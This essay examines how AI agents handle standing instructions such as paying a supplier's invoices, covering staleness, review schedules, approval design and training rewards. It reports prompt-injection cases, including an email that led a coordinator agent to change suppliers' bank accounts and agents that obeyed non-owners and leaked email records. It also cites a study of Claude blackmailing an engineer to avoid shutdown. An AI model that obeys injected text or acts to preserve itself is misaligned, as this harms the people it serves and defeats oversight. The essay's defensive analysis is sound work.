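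The words "necessary or incidental" help determine what an agent may do when the tools change. In Open Casebook's example, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline for the trip. Likewise, if Acme stops attaching its invoices and posts them on a website, an agent could reasonably download them from there. Open Casebook also describes an agent who is told to buy gaming books but has no authority to sign a seller's contract that would send the buyer's unrelated claims about school bullying to arbitration. Similarly, if Acme's new website requires consent to a three-year supply contract before showing the bill, the agent should withhold consent and ask its principal.

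### The danger of second-guessing

One objection is that this standard gives an agent an excuse to reconsider every instruction. Something changes almost every month that could affect whether the giver still wants to pay Acme. An agent that weighed every such change before each payment would lose the predictability that makes a standing instruction useful. The legal test doesn't settle the matter in advance either, because a court decides what was reasonable afterward, with evidence from both sides, while the agent has to decide before the invoice is due.

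The Restatement (Third) of Agency requires agents to comply with all lawful instructions from the principal. DeMott describes an agent as an extension of the principal, in contrast to fiduciaries, such as some trustees, who act as substitutes and do what they judge to be in someone's best interests. An agent that stops paying Acme because it thinks the toner is overpriced is acting as a substitute. If it holds a payment because the principal has just signed with another supplier, it is still trying to do what the principal wants.

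DeMott points out that principals can give interim instructions throughout the relationship, so an agent that suspects an instruction is out of date can also ask instead of deciding alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of sound instructions go stale each month, and that an agent correctly suspects 80% of those but wrongly suspects 5% of the ones that are still sound. Out of 1,000 instructions, the agent would suspect 24 of the 30 that had gone stale and about 48 of the 970 that hadn't, so about two-thirds of its suspicions would be wrong.

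So two out of three suspicions would be wrong, even though the agent is fairly good at spotting stale instructions. If it cancelled every instruction it suspected, it would cancel two good instructions for every stale one. If it asked instead, a giver with ten instructions would get less than one question a month. When a payment is already due, the agent can lower its estimate of the chance that the giver wants it paid, then choose between paying, holding and asking by expected cost, as before. It is better to ask when no payment is due, because the answer is not urgent then.

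Rasmusen asks who should bear the loss when an agent makes a contract that the principal would want to disavow. He argues that many of the legal doctrines make sense if the loss falls on whoever could have avoided the mistake with the least effort or expense. The same principle is useful for deciding who should watch for changes after an instruction is given. The giver knows that the contract with Acme has ended and can tell the agent in one sentence. The agent can easily check whether a folder still exists. The provider knows when it changed the model, which the giver and the agent may not know.

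### How quickly instructions go stale

People forget instructions they have given, so the agent also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on their remembering. How strong it should be depends on how quickly instructions go stale. If each instruction has a 3% chance of going stale in any month, the share still sound after $n$ months is $0.97^n$, which is about 69% after a year and 48% after two. The 3% is illustrative, and no study mentioned here measures the real rate.

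With the same assumption, it is possible to work out what regular reviews would achieve. Suppose the giver looks at the instruction every $T$ months and always corrects or deletes it if it has gone stale. The average share of the time for which it is stale is then

$$1-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}, \qquad \lambda = -\ln 0.97$$

| Time between reviews | Still sound when the review comes | Share of the time spent stale |
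|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 91% | 4% |
| 6 months | 83% | 9% |
| 12 months | 69% | 16% |
| 24 months | 48% | 29% |

Halving the time between reviews roughly halves the time an instruction stays out of date and doubles the work of reviewing it. A review every two years is plenty for an instruction to file newsletters in a folder, but every three or six months seems more sensible for an instruction to spend money.

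Instructions become outdated at different rates. "Pay Acme" may be safe to follow throughout a two-year contract and then become outdated the day the contract ends. "Call me whenever the smoke alarm goes off" may stay valid for as long as the person who gave it lives in the house. An agent that reviewed every instruction on the same schedule would therefore review some far too often and others too late.

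### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Any kind of change, eventually | Changes before the date |
| End condition | The one ending that the giver foresaw | All other endings |
| Review after a number of firings | Instructions that are busy and wrong | Instructions that have stopped firing |
| Reason recorded at set-up | Loss of that reason, if the agent can see it | Reasons the giver didn't mention |
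| Notice when the firing pattern shifts | Broken tools, model changes, sudden surges | A stale instruction that fires as regularly as ever |

The law has equivalents of the first two. The Montana statute *Circumstances that terminate agency* ends an agency, for everyone who has notice, when its term expires or its subject no longer exists.

An expiry date works even when there is no sign of change, which makes it valuable when the giver's aims change. Unlike a review after a number of firings, it also works when the instruction has stopped firing. But it stops sound instructions too. On the illustrative figures, the giver would still have wanted 69% of the instructions that expired after a year. An agent can reduce this problem by asking a week or two before the expiry date whether to continue. If the giver doesn't answer, payments to a printer supplier can lapse, but the agent should keep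 watching the smoke alarm. OpenAI's October 2025 rules for its models required a time limit on every scope of autonomous work. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can run without an end date, and OpenAI's help page illustrates the "Never end" setting with a reminder about a mother's birthday, for which it is obviously right.

ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can also stop when they meet an end condition, such as the arrival of a package. This suits errands with a clear finish. Acme's instruction might include "until the printer lease runs out". But the agent can miss an end condition, like any other trigger, so an instruction that lets it spend money should probably have an end date as well.

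### Regular review in hospitals

American hospitals have binding rules about reviewing standing instructions. A standing order lets a nurse begin treatment when a patient meets certain criteria, such as signs of a severe asthma attack, without first getting a doctor's order for that patient. As with the Acme instruction, one person makes a decision that someone else later applies to cases the first person hasn't seen.

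The Federal Register's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012) gave hospitals the flexibility to use standing orders, provided that medical staff, nursing and pharmacy approved them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *42 CFR § 482.24* (2020) also requires "periodic and regular review" by the medical staff and the nursing and pharmacy leadership of whether each order is still useful and safe. A yearly review is enough, but the hospital also needs a way to update an order sooner if national guidelines change. Reviewers are expected to check whether the order has led to avoidable harm and whether staff have been following it.

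A practitioner responsible for the patient also checks each use of the order. They have to date, time and sign it in the patient's record promptly, and can decline to sign if the treatment wasn't medically necessary. Unlike the yearly review, which covers whether the hospital should have the order at all, this check covers whether the order was right for this patient.

Agents that make purchases tend to offer only the first kind of check. Someone who approves each Acme bill as it comes in checks the amount and the date, and may do so for years without wondering whether they still need Acme. Once or twice a year, an agent could add that question to an approval request. It should include relevant facts, because most people would say yes to "Keep this instruction?" without thinking. For example, the agent could ask, "I've paid Acme $1,630 since January, and you sold the printer in May. Should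 I carry on?"

A review can also come after a set number of runs instead of on a set date. This makes sense for instructions whose mistakes add up, since twenty payments should be reviewed whether they took two years or two weeks. But a task that responds to every message in a busy Slack channel might run twenty times in a morning, and an instruction whose trigger has broken will never reach that number. Setting both a count and a date, and reviewing at whichever comes first, avoids both problems.

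Copies of an instruction need updating too. When a ChatGPT user shares a task, the recipient schedules a separate copy, and deleting the shared link doesn't delete copies that others have already made. If a finance manager shares "flag every Acme invoice over $1,000" with five colleagues and later lowers the limit to $500, the colleagues' copies will stay at $1,000 until each person changes theirs.

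### Reasons and firing patterns

The giver can record the reason in a few words when setting up the instruction, and doing so makes most of the other remedies work better. "Pay Acme's invoices, because we lease their printers until March 2028" includes an end date and helps the agent judge which changes matter. An email about returning the printers is clearly relevant, and a news story about Acme's new owner probably isn't. The court in *Williams v. Paine* used the same kind of information. However, people often have more than one reason and mention only the first that comes to mind. The giver may also buy paper from Acme, for example. When the stated reason lapses, the agent should therefore ask before it drops the instruction.

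The pattern of firings can reveal a change that nobody has mentioned. Suppose a supplier sends one invoice a month on average, at irregular times. If the invoices arrive independently of one another, the chance of seeing none for $t$ months is

$$P(\text{no invoice in } t \text{ months}) = e^{-t}$$

This is about 14% for two months and 5% for three. Two quiet months are hardly worth a message, but three might be. If Acme always bills on the first of the month, ten days of silence is already suspicious. The agent can't tell from the silence whether the giver has cancelled the contract, Acme has changed its address or somebody has renamed a folder. It can check the spam folder and the folder list first and ask the giver only if those look normal.

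ChatGPT may automatically pause inactive tasks, though OpenAI's help page doesn't say how long a task has to be inactive first. This stops tasks that nobody needs, but it could also stop an instruction that is meant to act rarely, such as one that watches for a yearly insurance bill. Archiving or deleting a task's chat can pause the task too, so a user who tidies up old conversations might stop a payment by accident. The pause for inactivity would also miss the stale Acme instruction, which counts as active because it pays a renewal every quarter. Inactivity is a good enough reason to ask the giver whether an instruction still applies, but not to stop it without an answer.

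A change of model is the only kind of change whose effects a provider can check beforehand. The provider could run the new model, with actions switched off, on the last twenty or so occasions when an instruction fired or nearly fired, and compare its decisions with the old model's. If the decisions match, the giver needn't hear about the change. If the new model would have paid a quotation that the old one left alone, the giver should see that case before the switch. The giver may then find that the old model's decision was wrong, so the comparison also serves as a review of the instruction.

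## Triggers that outsiders can set off, and what the saved instruction authorises

Anyone who knows the giver's email address can set off the trigger "whenever an email arrives", and their message also supplies the text that the agent then acts on. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, a 2026 paper, calls the inbox an "untrusted channel" because any email can contain hostile instructions. Outsiders can't set off "every Friday at five", although they may have written some of the emails the agent reads on Friday.

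"Whenever an invoice from Acme arrives, pay it" still has the agent act on an outsider's request for money, although it looks safer because it names a sender. The agent can't ignore every request from outsiders, because then it would never pay a bill.

### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose an email arrives from Acme's usual address with a $400 invoice and a note that Acme has changed banks. If the note is true, the agent should pay into the new account. If somebody has broken into Acme's mailbox and the agent pays, the money goes to the intruder and the person who gave the instruction still owes Acme $400. Neither a $1,000 spending limit nor a filter on the sender would stop the payment, because the amount is ordinary and the email comes from Acme's usual address.

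People fall for this too. The FBI calls fraud of this kind business email compromise, and its cybercrime reporting centre, IC3, says it cost $3 billion in 2025. Only investment fraud cost more. Most of the money went by wire transfer, CyberScoop reports, and wire transfers are often hard to get back.

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tested a very similar case on a simulated firm with five agents. One read suppliers' emails, one checked invoices against orders, one approved payments and one made them. The fifth, a coordinator, assigned work and kept the bank's list of payees. The test email came from a supplier's usual address with a genuine invoice, announced a new bank account and asked any AI assistant to update the firm's records. The request reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in 7. In one of those 7 runs, it also replaced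 the accounts of two other suppliers.

No money went missing, because the agents had already approved each invoice with the old account. The next payment would have gone to the wrong account, perhaps a month later, when nobody was thinking about the email.

Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with a small program that passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The other agents never saw the request, and no account changed in another 40 runs. The test used a single email and GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so the rate of 7 in 40 is weak evidence of how often current agents would be fooled. The result of the repair is better evidence, because the repair works even if the model can't recognise a trick. But it suits only jobs that need a few fixed facts, so it wouldn't suit an agent that has to read customers' complaints to summarise them.

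Dividing the work among several agents gave less protection than it might seem to. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted material, it can reach private data, and it can change things or send them out. Each of the five agents followed the rule, but the team as a whole had all three properties, because text from the inbox passed from one agent to the next until it reached some that could act. A single agent that reads the giver's email, sees the bank balance and pays Acme has all three by itself.

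An agent that reads the whole email still has to work out where its permission comes from. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests this with pairs of nearly identical emails. In one pair, the user has asked the agent to handle scheduling emails for a workshop. In the harmless version, the sender invites the user's agent to confirm a slot, and the agent should do so. The hostile version adds a claim that the agent already has approval to act. That claim gives the agent no authority, because only the user can give such approval. Agents have often missed this distinction. Those in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, and disclosed 124 email records in the process.

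### How risky are outsiders in practice?

Rule software has had the same weakness for years. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017) analysed 19,323 different IFTTT rules that users had published by May 2016. They labelled each trigger and action by who could cause it and who could see it. A rule had an integrity violation if it let less trusted people control something that only more trusted people should, and a secrecy violation if it passed private information to a wider audience.

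One rule set the user's phone wallpaper to the top-voted photo in a Reddit forum, so strangers could choose the picture. Another copied every email attachment to a cloud folder, which could spread a malicious file to all of the user's devices. A third published every photo taken on a phone. That might suit someone on a road trip, but if they forgot to switch the rule off and later photographed their passport, it would publish that photo too.

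In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) studied the same question using rules that 28 people had actually installed. They ran a similar automatic analysis, then used the rules' titles and a survey of their owners to judge which rules could do real harm.

| | Surbatovich and colleagues | Cobb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 19,323 published | 743 installed |
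| Flagged by the automatic analysis | 50% | 57% |
| With a possible integrity violation | 33% | 43% |
| With a possible secrecy violation | 27% | 36% |
| Harmful on closer inspection | Nearly two-thirds of a sample of 200 flagged rules | Just over 3% of all rules for secrecy, under 9% for integrity |

The studies largely agree on how many rules outsiders can trigger, but not on how often this could cause harm. If the 2017 sample was typical, about 30% of all published rules could have caused harm. The 2020 figures add up to about 12% at most.

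Much of the gap comes from context. The 2017 analysis had to allow for cloud folders being shared, and the paper acknowledged that this would overstate the risk. Every participant with such a rule told Cobb and colleagues that the folder or document was private. Many rules that appeared to email other people emailed only the rule's owner. Of the rules with a possible integrity violation, 64% only kept a log or notified the user.

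The two studies also used different standards. The earlier standard was whether a rule could plausibly hurt somebody, and the later one was whether it was likely to hurt the person who had installed it. The later standard is more useful to someone deciding whether to worry, but the sample was small and unusual, with 28 participants from home-automation forums, 27 of them men. People who had suffered serious harm may have stopped using such rules and so be missing from the sample. The 9% also includes 40 rules whose effects are unknown because they started some other automation that the researchers couldn't inspect.

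Context also added some risks. Cobb and colleagues found 162 rules that were especially likely to react to other people, such as family members or neighbours, who might not know the rules existed. The automatic analysis had classified 53 of these rules as safe.

The low figures for installed rules are only partly reassuring for language-model agents, because an IFTTT rule can do just one thing. A stranger who sets off a rule that adds a line to a spreadsheet can only add that line. If an agent does the same job, the stranger's text might cause it to use anything else it can access. The instruction "Log every invoice that arrives" is harmless in IFTTT but much riskier for an agent that can also access the instruction giver's bank account.

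Removing access that a job doesn't need is therefore an easy precaution. A new Claude Code task includes all of the user's connected services by default, and Anthropic tells users to remove the ones the task doesn't need. Alhindi tested a similar restriction against a standard set of simulated attacks, which succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could use every function and 7% when it could use only those the task required. In about half of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent paid the attacker using the payment function it needed for paying a bill.

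### Assignment and approval

According to Claude Code's documentation, Claude carries out the saved prompt as its assignment when a trigger fires, but the prompt "can't act as approval or consent" for actions during the run. The trigger shows only that an authorised session on the owner's account stored the prompt earlier. Someone who saved the Acme invoice instruction in January hasn't thereby agreed to a change of bank that Acme announces in June.

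Text that arrives with the trigger has even less authority. Other software can start a Claude Code run through what Anthropic calls an API trigger, and can include text such as the details of a server fault. Claude receives this text labelled as untrusted data, with a direction not to follow any instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to. The label matters because anyone who obtains the task's access token can send such text.

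The owner therefore has to write the exception carefully. "Investigate the alert in the message" tells the agent to treat the text as a description of a problem, while "do what the message says" lets whoever sent the message control the agent. The owner could make a similar distinction in the Acme instruction: "Take the amount from the invoice, but pay only into the account I've saved for Acme."

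If the saved prompt can't count as consent, permission has to come from something else while the person who gave the instruction is away. In Claude Code, it comes mostly from settings, such as which services the task can reach. In auto mode, the usual mode, a separate model also allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the owner's approval. A run still stops for an answer if an action matches a rule that requires one, or if the separate model keeps blocking what Claude tries to do.

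In another mode, Accept edits, permission also depends on what started the run. If the owner's schedule starts it, Claude can usually publish a new private page without asking. If an API call or a GitHub event starts it, Claude has to ask first. The same distinction would make sense for email, since an outsider can send an invoice but can't change the giver's schedule.

ChatGPT relies more visibly on approval just before it acts. According to OpenAI's help page, sending a message or changing data in another app may require approval, in which case the task pauses until the user reviews it. The user could then spot Acme's new bank account. But if the pause holds up the whole task, a false invoice on Friday could also keep the agent from handling a genuine one on Saturday.

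### Waiting for someone who is asleep

Pausing for approval does little harm when a bill isn't due yet, but it can defeat the purpose of other instructions. If a shop owner tells an agent to restart their online shop whenever it goes down at night, and the agent asks for approval first, the shop stays down until the owner reads the request in the morning.

More careful agents ask the user more often. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested Fo, their own company's assistant, on errands with traps, such as a hint to email someone the user hadn't approved. In 94% of these runs, Fo did nothing the user hadn't agreed to, compared with 59–75% for three models with only basic instructions. A simulated user had to reply to Fo 0.82 times per run on these tasks, and to the other models 0.23–0.50 times. On matched tasks where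 the right answer was always yes, the figures were 0.42 for Fo and 0.06–0.19 for the others.

All the assistants had the same tools, and most of the extra replies came from Fo's general set-up, including its fuller instructions. Adding checks that hold a risky message before it is sent raised the figure only from 0.77 to 0.82, and the number of clear harms fell from five to none. This suggests that stopping a few specific actions requires far fewer extra replies than telling an agent to be cautious about everything. However, the company has an interest in the result. The simulated user is also always available, so the study doesn't measure time spent waiting for replies.

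Approval also protects less than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high rate is expected. But according to an account of Anthropic's data on the website Hyrax, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the model that makes these decisions in auto mode caught 937. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. If people check invoices no better than that, the giver would be safer with an agent that simply holds a doubtful payment.

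Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem to read plans more carefully. Someone giving a standing instruction may likewise pay more attention to a few limits when setting it up than to forty separate requests.

### Grading authority by amount, recipient and reversibility

An agent can often avoid choosing between waiting and acting by doing the part of the task that is easy to undo. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring tool triggers Claude Code when errors accumulate. Claude investigates and drafts a fix before the on-call engineer reviews it, so the work doesn't have to wait for approval until it is nearly finished.

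Payments can follow the same pattern. The grades proposed below are for a giver who has saved Acme's bank details and set a $1,000 limit.

| What the email leads to | Amount | Recipient | Can the giver undo it? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing the invoice | None | Nobody | Yes | Act without reporting |
| Paying the usual bill | $400 | Acme's saved account | Probably, through a refund | Pay, then report |
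| Paying for a year's supplies | $4,000 | Acme's saved account | Perhaps, if Acme agrees | Prepare the payment and ask |
| Paying the usual bill into a new account | $400 | Unknown | Probably not | Hold and ask |
| Changing Acme's saved account | None | Unknown | Only until the next payment | Ask |

The recipient matters most when an outsider may have set off the trigger. If the agent can pay only Acme's saved account, a stranger who sends a false invoice can at worst make the giver overpay Acme, which is usually fixable. A limit on the amount reduces the loss if the check on the recipient fails. If the agent can pay at most $500 at a time, twice a month, a giver who checks the account every month would lose no more than $1,000 before noticing.

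The last row is easy to get wrong because changing a saved account moves no money and takes only a moment to reverse. An agent that looked only at the amount and the ease of undoing would go ahead. In Alhindi's test, that change would have misdirected later payments. An agent should treat a change to the payee list as seriously as the payments that will depend on it.

Advance consent can work if it comes with limits like these. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets users approve the exact purchase and its payment when they are present, or approve in advance a set of constraints that any purchase made in their absence must meet. Ordinary software should check the constraints wherever it can, because if a limit exists only in the saved prompt, a persuasive email could affect how the model interprets it.

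The agent also has to ask the right person. If it checks the new bank details by replying to Acme's email, an attacker who controls the mailbox will confirm them. The giver should call Acme on a number they already had. The agent's request to the giver should preferably appear in its app, because an attacker can easily imitate the emails that an automated rule sends, as Cobb and colleagues point out. A giver who is used to approving payments by email might approve one that their agent never asked about.

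## Training agents to interpret standing instructions

Spending limits, payment records and approval requests work outside the model. Training could improve the model's own judgement, for example about whether a document is a bill or whether a contract is still in force. The memory systems tested on PM-Bench leave the model's weights unchanged. Even the one that Bei and colleagues built, which learns from feedback, stores its lessons as text.

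The closest published training work covers related skills, such as offering unrequested help or choosing when to speak in a group. None of it rewards a model for following a "whenever" instruction over weeks of changing circumstances.

### What researchers have trained so far

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models to offer help with coding, writing and daily life. They recorded what people did on their computers and used GPT-4o to simulate similar activity, which gave them 6,790 events for training. At each event, the model could propose a task or stay silent.

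They trained a small reward model to judge the proposals automatically, using examples that three annotators had marked as acceptable or not. The model matched the majority's verdicts with an F1 score of 91.8% on 120 new examples. GPT-4o did much worse as a judge. It accepted the agent's offer in every test case where the agent offered help the user didn't need.

The training helped only modestly. On 233 real events, one small model's F1 score rose from 60.7% to 66.5%, and the share of its offers that were unwanted fell from 56% to 50%. The reward model also scored this test, so any systematic errors in its judgments would distort the result. Newer models still have this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the memory system from Bei and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 39% on the same benchmark, and GPT-5.2's needless reminders on TriggerBench suggest a similar tendency.

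Ding, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProActor*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their model followed customer-support chats and mortgage consultations, proposed software actions and marked each one as ready or not. For the labels, another model read each whole conversation and marked all the turns at which an action would have been suitable. This is fairer than insisting on a single moment, since a bill due in thirty days can be paid on most of them. The choice of reward had a large effect on the mortgage data:

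| What the reward measured | Proposed actions marked ready | Fault trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| How well the best proposed action matched the labels | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| A judge model's view of how proactive the agent was | 46.5% | 3.6% |
| A mixture, with up to 30% weight on the judge | 15.6% | 1.3% |

The fault trigger rate counts actions that the model marked as ready when the labels didn't support them. The first reward gave no credit for timing, and the model trained with it hardly ever acted. On the customer-support data, the gap between the first two rewards was smaller (24% versus 55%).

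One of the study's timing measures would be unsuitable for payments because it gives credit for actions the model proposes before the suitable period begins. Preparing a loan form early is helpful, but an agent should not pay an invoice before it arrives.

Training by imitation alone can make a model stay silent too often. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) generated 16,000 group conversations and trained models to speak or stay silent at each turn. Silence was right at most turns, and models trained by imitation missed about half of the moments when they should have spoken. Reinforcement learning with different penalties for misses and false interruptions cut misses to about 20%, but raised false interruptions from about 4% to about 20%. The imbalance is even greater in an inbox, where perhaps one email in hundreds is an Acme invoice.

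*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the study closest to prospective memory. It trained a model to watch another agent work and either remind it of something or stay silent. The model was rewarded if the other agent finished its task. Before training, the model's reminders slightly lowered the agent's average score, from 0.709 to 0.693. Training the model to imitate a stronger one raised the score to 0.720, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.734. On a different set of 85 tasks, the trained model's reminders raised the success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, or about three more tasks.

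In a separate test, an untrained but much stronger model gave the reminders, and forcing it to give one at every step barely changed the average result. A needless payment does far more harm than a needless reminder, so the reward for a payment agent has to put much more weight on restraint.

### Learning a condition from successes and failures

Another approach is to learn when a behaviour should run and write that condition down. *Learning When Skills Work* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this with "skills", which are written instructions that an agent reads before a task. The method changes the skill's text but not the model's weights.

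The method starts with successive versions of a skill, revised by earlier software. It finds the revision at which a behaviour became much more or less common, then looks for tasks that went from failure to success at that point, or the reverse. A language model compares the situations where the behaviour helped with those where it did harm, and writes a condition that separates them. In a simulated plant experiment, for instance, the agent learned to water its pots by standing them in the sink, but only if the pots already contained soil and seeds and the sink was off.

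The paper reports an average triggering accuracy of 91.47% across five benchmarks and four models. Triggering accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent used the behaviour when the written condition held and withheld it when the condition didn't. The method itself inferred the condition, so an agent could score 100% by obeying a wrong one. For example, an agent that took "invoice" to mean any document with a price on it, and paid every such document, would have perfect triggering accuracy.

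The figure is also easier to reach than it looks if the conditions seldom hold. In another of the paper's tests, they were false in 342 of 494 cases. An agent that never used any of the behaviours would score 69% on that mix.

The other test gives better evidence that the conditions were useful. Zhang and colleagues restored the agent to the moment before a decision and applied the learned behaviours whether or not the condition held. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several apps, the behaviours rescued 14.0% of cases and spoiled 7.0% when the condition held. When it didn't, they rescued 9.5% and spoiled 29.5%. On a shopping benchmark, the benefit was slight even when the condition held, with 17.6% rescued and 14.7% spoiled.

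Failures helped the method learn the conditions. When it was given only cases in which a behaviour had helped, the conditions became too permissive, and average success on three benchmarks fell from 67.9% to 64.1% as a result. An agent learning what counts as an Acme invoice would likewise need to see the quotation it shouldn't have paid, as well as the bills it was right to pay.

### A training month for the Acme instruction

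This is a proposal for a kind of training data that nobody has published. Each episode simulates a month of about 200 emails. The agent has instructions to pay Acme's invoices and can see the inbox, the sent mail and its own payment record. The simulator also stores facts the agent can't see.

| Day | What the agent sees | What is really going on | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Invoice 1047 for $400 | It is the usual bill | Pay |
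| 8 | A quotation that looks like a bill | Nobody has ordered anything | Stay silent |
| 12 | An invoice for $4,000 for a year's supplies | The giver agreed to it by phone in half of the episodes and has never heard of it in the rest | Ask, then follow the answer |
| 17 | Invoice 1047 again, with a reminder | Acme hasn't noticed the payment | Stay silent |
| 20 | The giver's email to Acme cancelling paper deliveries | The paper contract ends that day | Stay silent |
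| 24 | An invoice for $90 for paper | In half of the episodes it covers an earlier delivery, and in the rest it is a mistake | Ask, then follow the answer |
| 27 | A "statement of account" for $400 | It is the next usual bill under a new heading | Pay |

The other emails need no action. Because the designers wrote the hidden facts, ordinary software can work out the due set at every step. This set contains the payments on days 3 and 27, the two questions, and any payment the giver then approves.

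The details have to vary between episodes. If the large invoice always came on day 12, or the agent always had to ask about bills over $1,000, the model could learn that pattern and ignore the rest of the inbox. Some months should contain no surprises. Other episodes should use different triggers, such as a smoke alarm, where waiting to ask could be the worst choice.

The agent also needs more than two options. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a paper on when agents should step in, distinguishes between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. For Acme, preparing the $4,000 payment would count as assisting.

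### What different rewards would teach

Suppose 20 emails in a month mention Acme, four of them are bills the giver wants paid, and the agent can only pay or do nothing. The table compares three agents under three rewards. The reward in the last column adds 1 point for each correct payment and subtracts 2 for each wrong payment and 1 for each missed bill.

| Agent | Correct payments | Wrong payments | +1 per correct payment | Same, but −10 per wrong payment | +1 correct, −2 wrong, −1 missed |
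|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays every time | 4 | 16 | 4 | −156 | −28 |
| Never pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Usually recognises a bill | 3 | 1 | 3 | −7 | 0 |

A reward for correct payments alone favours the agent that pays every time, because its sixteen wrong payments do not lower its reward. The heavy penalty favours the agent that never pays. Only the last reward favours the agent that has begun to tell bills from other emails.

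A short formula explains why. If a correct payment earns $h$, a wrong one costs $c$ and a missed bill costs $m$, then paying has a higher expected reward than doing nothing when the chance $p$ that the bill should be paid satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{c+h+m}$$

The threshold is zero with no penalty for wrong payments, 91% with the heavy penalty, and 50% with the last reward. An agent that could be 95% sure would still pay under the heavy penalty, but early in training only three out of four of its payments are right, so it does better by not paying. Once it stops paying, it can no longer learn from its attempts how to tell a bill from a quotation.

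Letting the agent ask questions creates another shortcut. If questions carry no penalty and the giver always answers correctly, an agent can get a perfect score by asking about all 20 emails. If each question loses the agent 0.1 points, it earns 2 points by asking about every email and 3.8 by asking only about the two that the third agent got wrong.

There is an even chance that the giver agreed to the $4,000 day-12 invoice. Under the last reward, paying at once and staying silent each average −0.5, while asking averages +0.4 after the penalty for asking. The agent therefore learns to ask without anyone writing a rule about large invoices.

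These numbers are too simple for real use. Penalties should vary with the size and reversibility of each payment. The simulated giver should sometimes reply late, or approve a request without reading it, because an agent trained with a perfect giver would rely too much on asking questions. The firm limits should also stay in ordinary software. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of such systems, points out that people can inspect rules, while learned policies don't specify what an agent may do, to whom and under how much uncertainty.

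### Where the right answers come from

A simulator's designers invent its right answers and can include only the changes they think of. Training on real instructions needs another source of right answers.

The most obvious training signal is what users do afterwards. If the giver cancels a payment, it was probably wrong. But people correct only the mistakes they notice, so training that counts every uncorrected decision as right will reward the agent for mistakes that are hard to see. Approval is also a weak signal when people approve nearly everything. *Proactive Service Agents* warns against treating trust, engagement or acceptance as something to maximise. *PRISM* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to step in, estimates separately whether the user needs help and whether they would accept it. These can differ in the Acme case, where a giver may approve a $90 bill for paper without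 wanting any more paper.

Later events can also make labels misleading. In the study by Ding and colleagues, a model produced the labels after reading the whole conversation. This helps identify good opportunities, but an agent shouldn't lose points for paying a valid invoice on Monday because Acme went bankrupt on Thursday. A label should depend on what the agent could have found out by the time it had to decide.

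A person's stated reason for an instruction is available before anything goes wrong, but it may be incomplete, and someone still has to decide what it implies. For example, "We lease their printers" includes nothing about the $90 paper bill.

A panel can supply many answers. Lu and colleagues' annotators agreed more than 91% of the time on the test examples, which is encouraging. But agreement among strangers shows what most people would want, and the hard cases depend on what the person who gave the instruction wants. Three sensible bookkeepers might all hold a $4,000 invoice, not knowing that this person accepted it by phone last week. Model judges are cheaper but share this weakness, and they can add others, such as GPT-4o's readiness to accept needless help.

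It makes sense to use each source for what it can settle. *PASK* (2026), a system that offers unrequested help, uses code to check whether the agent stepped in at an appropriate time and a model to judge whether the help was needed. For payments, code could check the amount, the account and whether the agent has already paid. For doubtful cases, developers could show the person setting up an instruction a few invented invoices and ask which they would want paid. The answers would come from the person who gave the instruction, before they knew the outcome, though few people would have the patience for more than three or four invoices.

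### Training on cases or on reasons

A model trained on good answers may still fail to generalize to other instructions. It could train on thousands of Acme invoices and become good at handling invoices without getting any better at following "call me whenever the smoke alarm goes off".

Anthropic had a similar problem when it tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This only lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%.

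The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. Just 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as much larger sets of the original dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

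Part of the explanation may be that an agent can draw several lessons from the same case. If it holds back a $4,000 payment to Acme in training, it could learn that large bills need approval, that unusual ones do, or that Acme is untrustworthy. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models trained on identical examples can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

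However, Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither Lindsey nor Kutasov and colleagues studied standing instructions, so the case for training on reasons rests on an analogy.

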